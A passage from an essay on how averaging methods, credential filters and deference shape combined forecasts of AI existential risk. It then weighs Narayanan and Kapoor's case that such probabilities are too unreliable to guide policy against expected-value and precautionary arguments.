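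Forecasts near 0% or 100% also affect the geometric mean of the odds much more than the mean. If the most worried forecaster went from 95% to 99.99%, the mean would rise by only about one percentage point, but the geometric mean would rise from 11% to 38%. A single forecast of 0%, such as LeCun's, would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other forecasts.

A credential requirement can determine the result by limiting whose forecasts are averaged. Suppose the forecaster who gives 95% has no degree, and a journalist counts only people with doctorates. This standard looks neutral, but it cuts the combined estimate by between half and five-sixths, depending on the averaging method. Readers of the article see only that "experts" put the risk at 4.5%. If the journalist instead counts only people who have published on AI risk, the superforecaster who gives 0.4% may be excluded, and the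 "expert" figure rises to 36%. In a real group, the effect can depend on who happens to hold the credential. Requiring a doctorate would exclude Yudkowsky but keep Yampolskiy, who is just as alarmed.

Anyone who filters forecasters by credentials can show the filter's effect by giving the result with and without it. If the two results are close, the argument about credentials hardly matters for that group. If they are far apart, most of the answer comes from the filter, and readers should look at the excluded forecasters' reasons before accepting the filtered result.

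People who copy one another cause the opposite problem. If two followers of the most worried forecaster join the group and repeat the 95% estimate, the mean rises from 27% to 50% and the median from 6.5% to 52.5%, though nobody has added any evidence. One extreme estimate has little effect on the median, but the median rises sharply here because half the group now gives the same extreme estimate.

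Tsvi (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, suggests that people should say when they are deferring to someone else. He had worked on AI safety, and when people asked in 2016 why he was studying decision theory, he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had said he was studying it mainly because Yudkowsky was. His listeners could then have weighed one man's opinion instead of what seemed to be a consensus. He thinks the apparent agreement that AGI would arrive within a decade was also partly an illusion created by unstated deference.

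In the comments, Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, questioned whether people should have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. Dai had thought at the time that several of Yudkowsky's decisions looked mistaken, such as the plan to win a race to superintelligence with a small team. He argued that anyone who meant to spend a career on the problem could have studied these questions first. That is a fair standard for professionals, but most readers will never have the time, so they depend on professionals to study the questions and to admit it when they haven't.

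### Acting on a disputed number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should stop looking for the right figure and choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their advice is attractive because three ways of averaging the same four people's estimates give 6.5%, 11% and 27%.

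The usual argument for doing more multiplies the chance of a loss by its size. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even an expensive precaution may be worthwhile. By this reasoning, a policy that would halve the risk is worth buying if it costs less than half the probability of a catastrophe times the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. With the invented estimates, the mean of 27% would justify spending up to about 13.5% of that value, and the median of 6.5% only about 3%. A policy that cost 1% would pass under any of the three averages, but one that cost 4% would pass or fail depending on which average was used.

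This calculation assumes that the policy reduces the risk. If restricting AI development would raise the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a higher probability of catastrophe makes the restriction worse. So a reader who has settled on a probability still has to ask how a given law would change it, and forecasters have studied that question much less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see a resemblance to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternity in hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which is so many people that almost any chance of preventing extinction would justify almost any sacrifice. The criticism is fair when applied to that argument, because only proof that the risk is zero could change its conclusion.

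The charge of Pascal's reasoning doesn't fit an argument that starts from a few per cent and counts only people now alive. Homeowners insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in any year, and nobody accuses them of it. In 2020 Scott Alexander criticized journalists who had told readers not to panic over the coronavirus, arguing that even if a disastrous pandemic had looked only 10% likely, that chance should have been the headline. Unlike someone making Pascal's argument, a person who reasons this way would relax if the probability turned out to be one in a million.

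Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority for society. But they object that nobody has good grounds for the 10% figure, whereas insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because they know how often houses burn down.

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that a measure should be helpful even if the risk is negligible is stricter than the rules people follow elsewhere, however. A sprinkler system would fail it, because in a building that never catches fire the system only costs money. The rule allows measures with everyday benefits, such as testing AI products for ordinary faults, but excludes anything that helps only in a disaster. They would add that governments should become quicker to respond to new evidence. That would make up for much of what the rule excludes if warnings arrive in time, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

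Which assumption is cautious also depends on the decision being made. Yudkowsky observed in 2001 that someone planning a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy lorries, when deciding how strong to make it. Forecasters who consider it cautious to predict that AI will change little are reasoning as if they were estimating revenue, but anyone deciding how carefully to build AI is in the engineer's position. The comparison makes the case for alarm look slightly stronger than it is, because a stronger bridge costs only money, while a long halt to AI could also delay medical treatments that would have saved lives.

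### Whose decision is it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must justify restrictions because, in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on companies releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would impose a definite loss on users to prevent a speculative one. But the principle leaves open who should protect the public from companies that build dangerous systems. Those companies also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can reject their belief that the systems are safe.

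Recht reports a broader worry from Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of how societies govern science and technology. She calls quantified risk assessments, cost-benefit analyses and forecasts "technologies of hubris" because putting numbers on uncertainty makes it seem controllable. She argues that once a decision looks technical, only people with particular expertise may take part in it, although it affects everyone. This excludes other kinds of knowledge and the public's own values. Daniel Sarewitz, also cited by Recht, doubts that more research would help, because opponents with different values can always find something new to argue about in the data, until politicians set the science aside and do what they prefer.

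Saffron Huang made a similar criticism of AI 2027. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she calls the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She objects that the scenario's authors emphasized their credentials in forecasting and research, which she thinks misleads people who haven't thought much about AI.

Jasanoff's worry is justified wherever people use a probability in place of a choice about values. No forecaster can tell a country how many years of medical progress to give up for a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction, and an expert who announces that a 5% risk "requires" a halt has answered that question without saying so. But removing the numbers wouldn't give the decision to the public, because while governments do nothing, a few companies decide how much risk everyone runs.

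Words can also hide disagreements that numbers reveal. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put their own limit near 0.015%. They use the example to show how differently people interpret the same number, and they would prefer to drop the numbers. But her number also showed that she and they meant very different things by optimism, which the label alone would not have shown.
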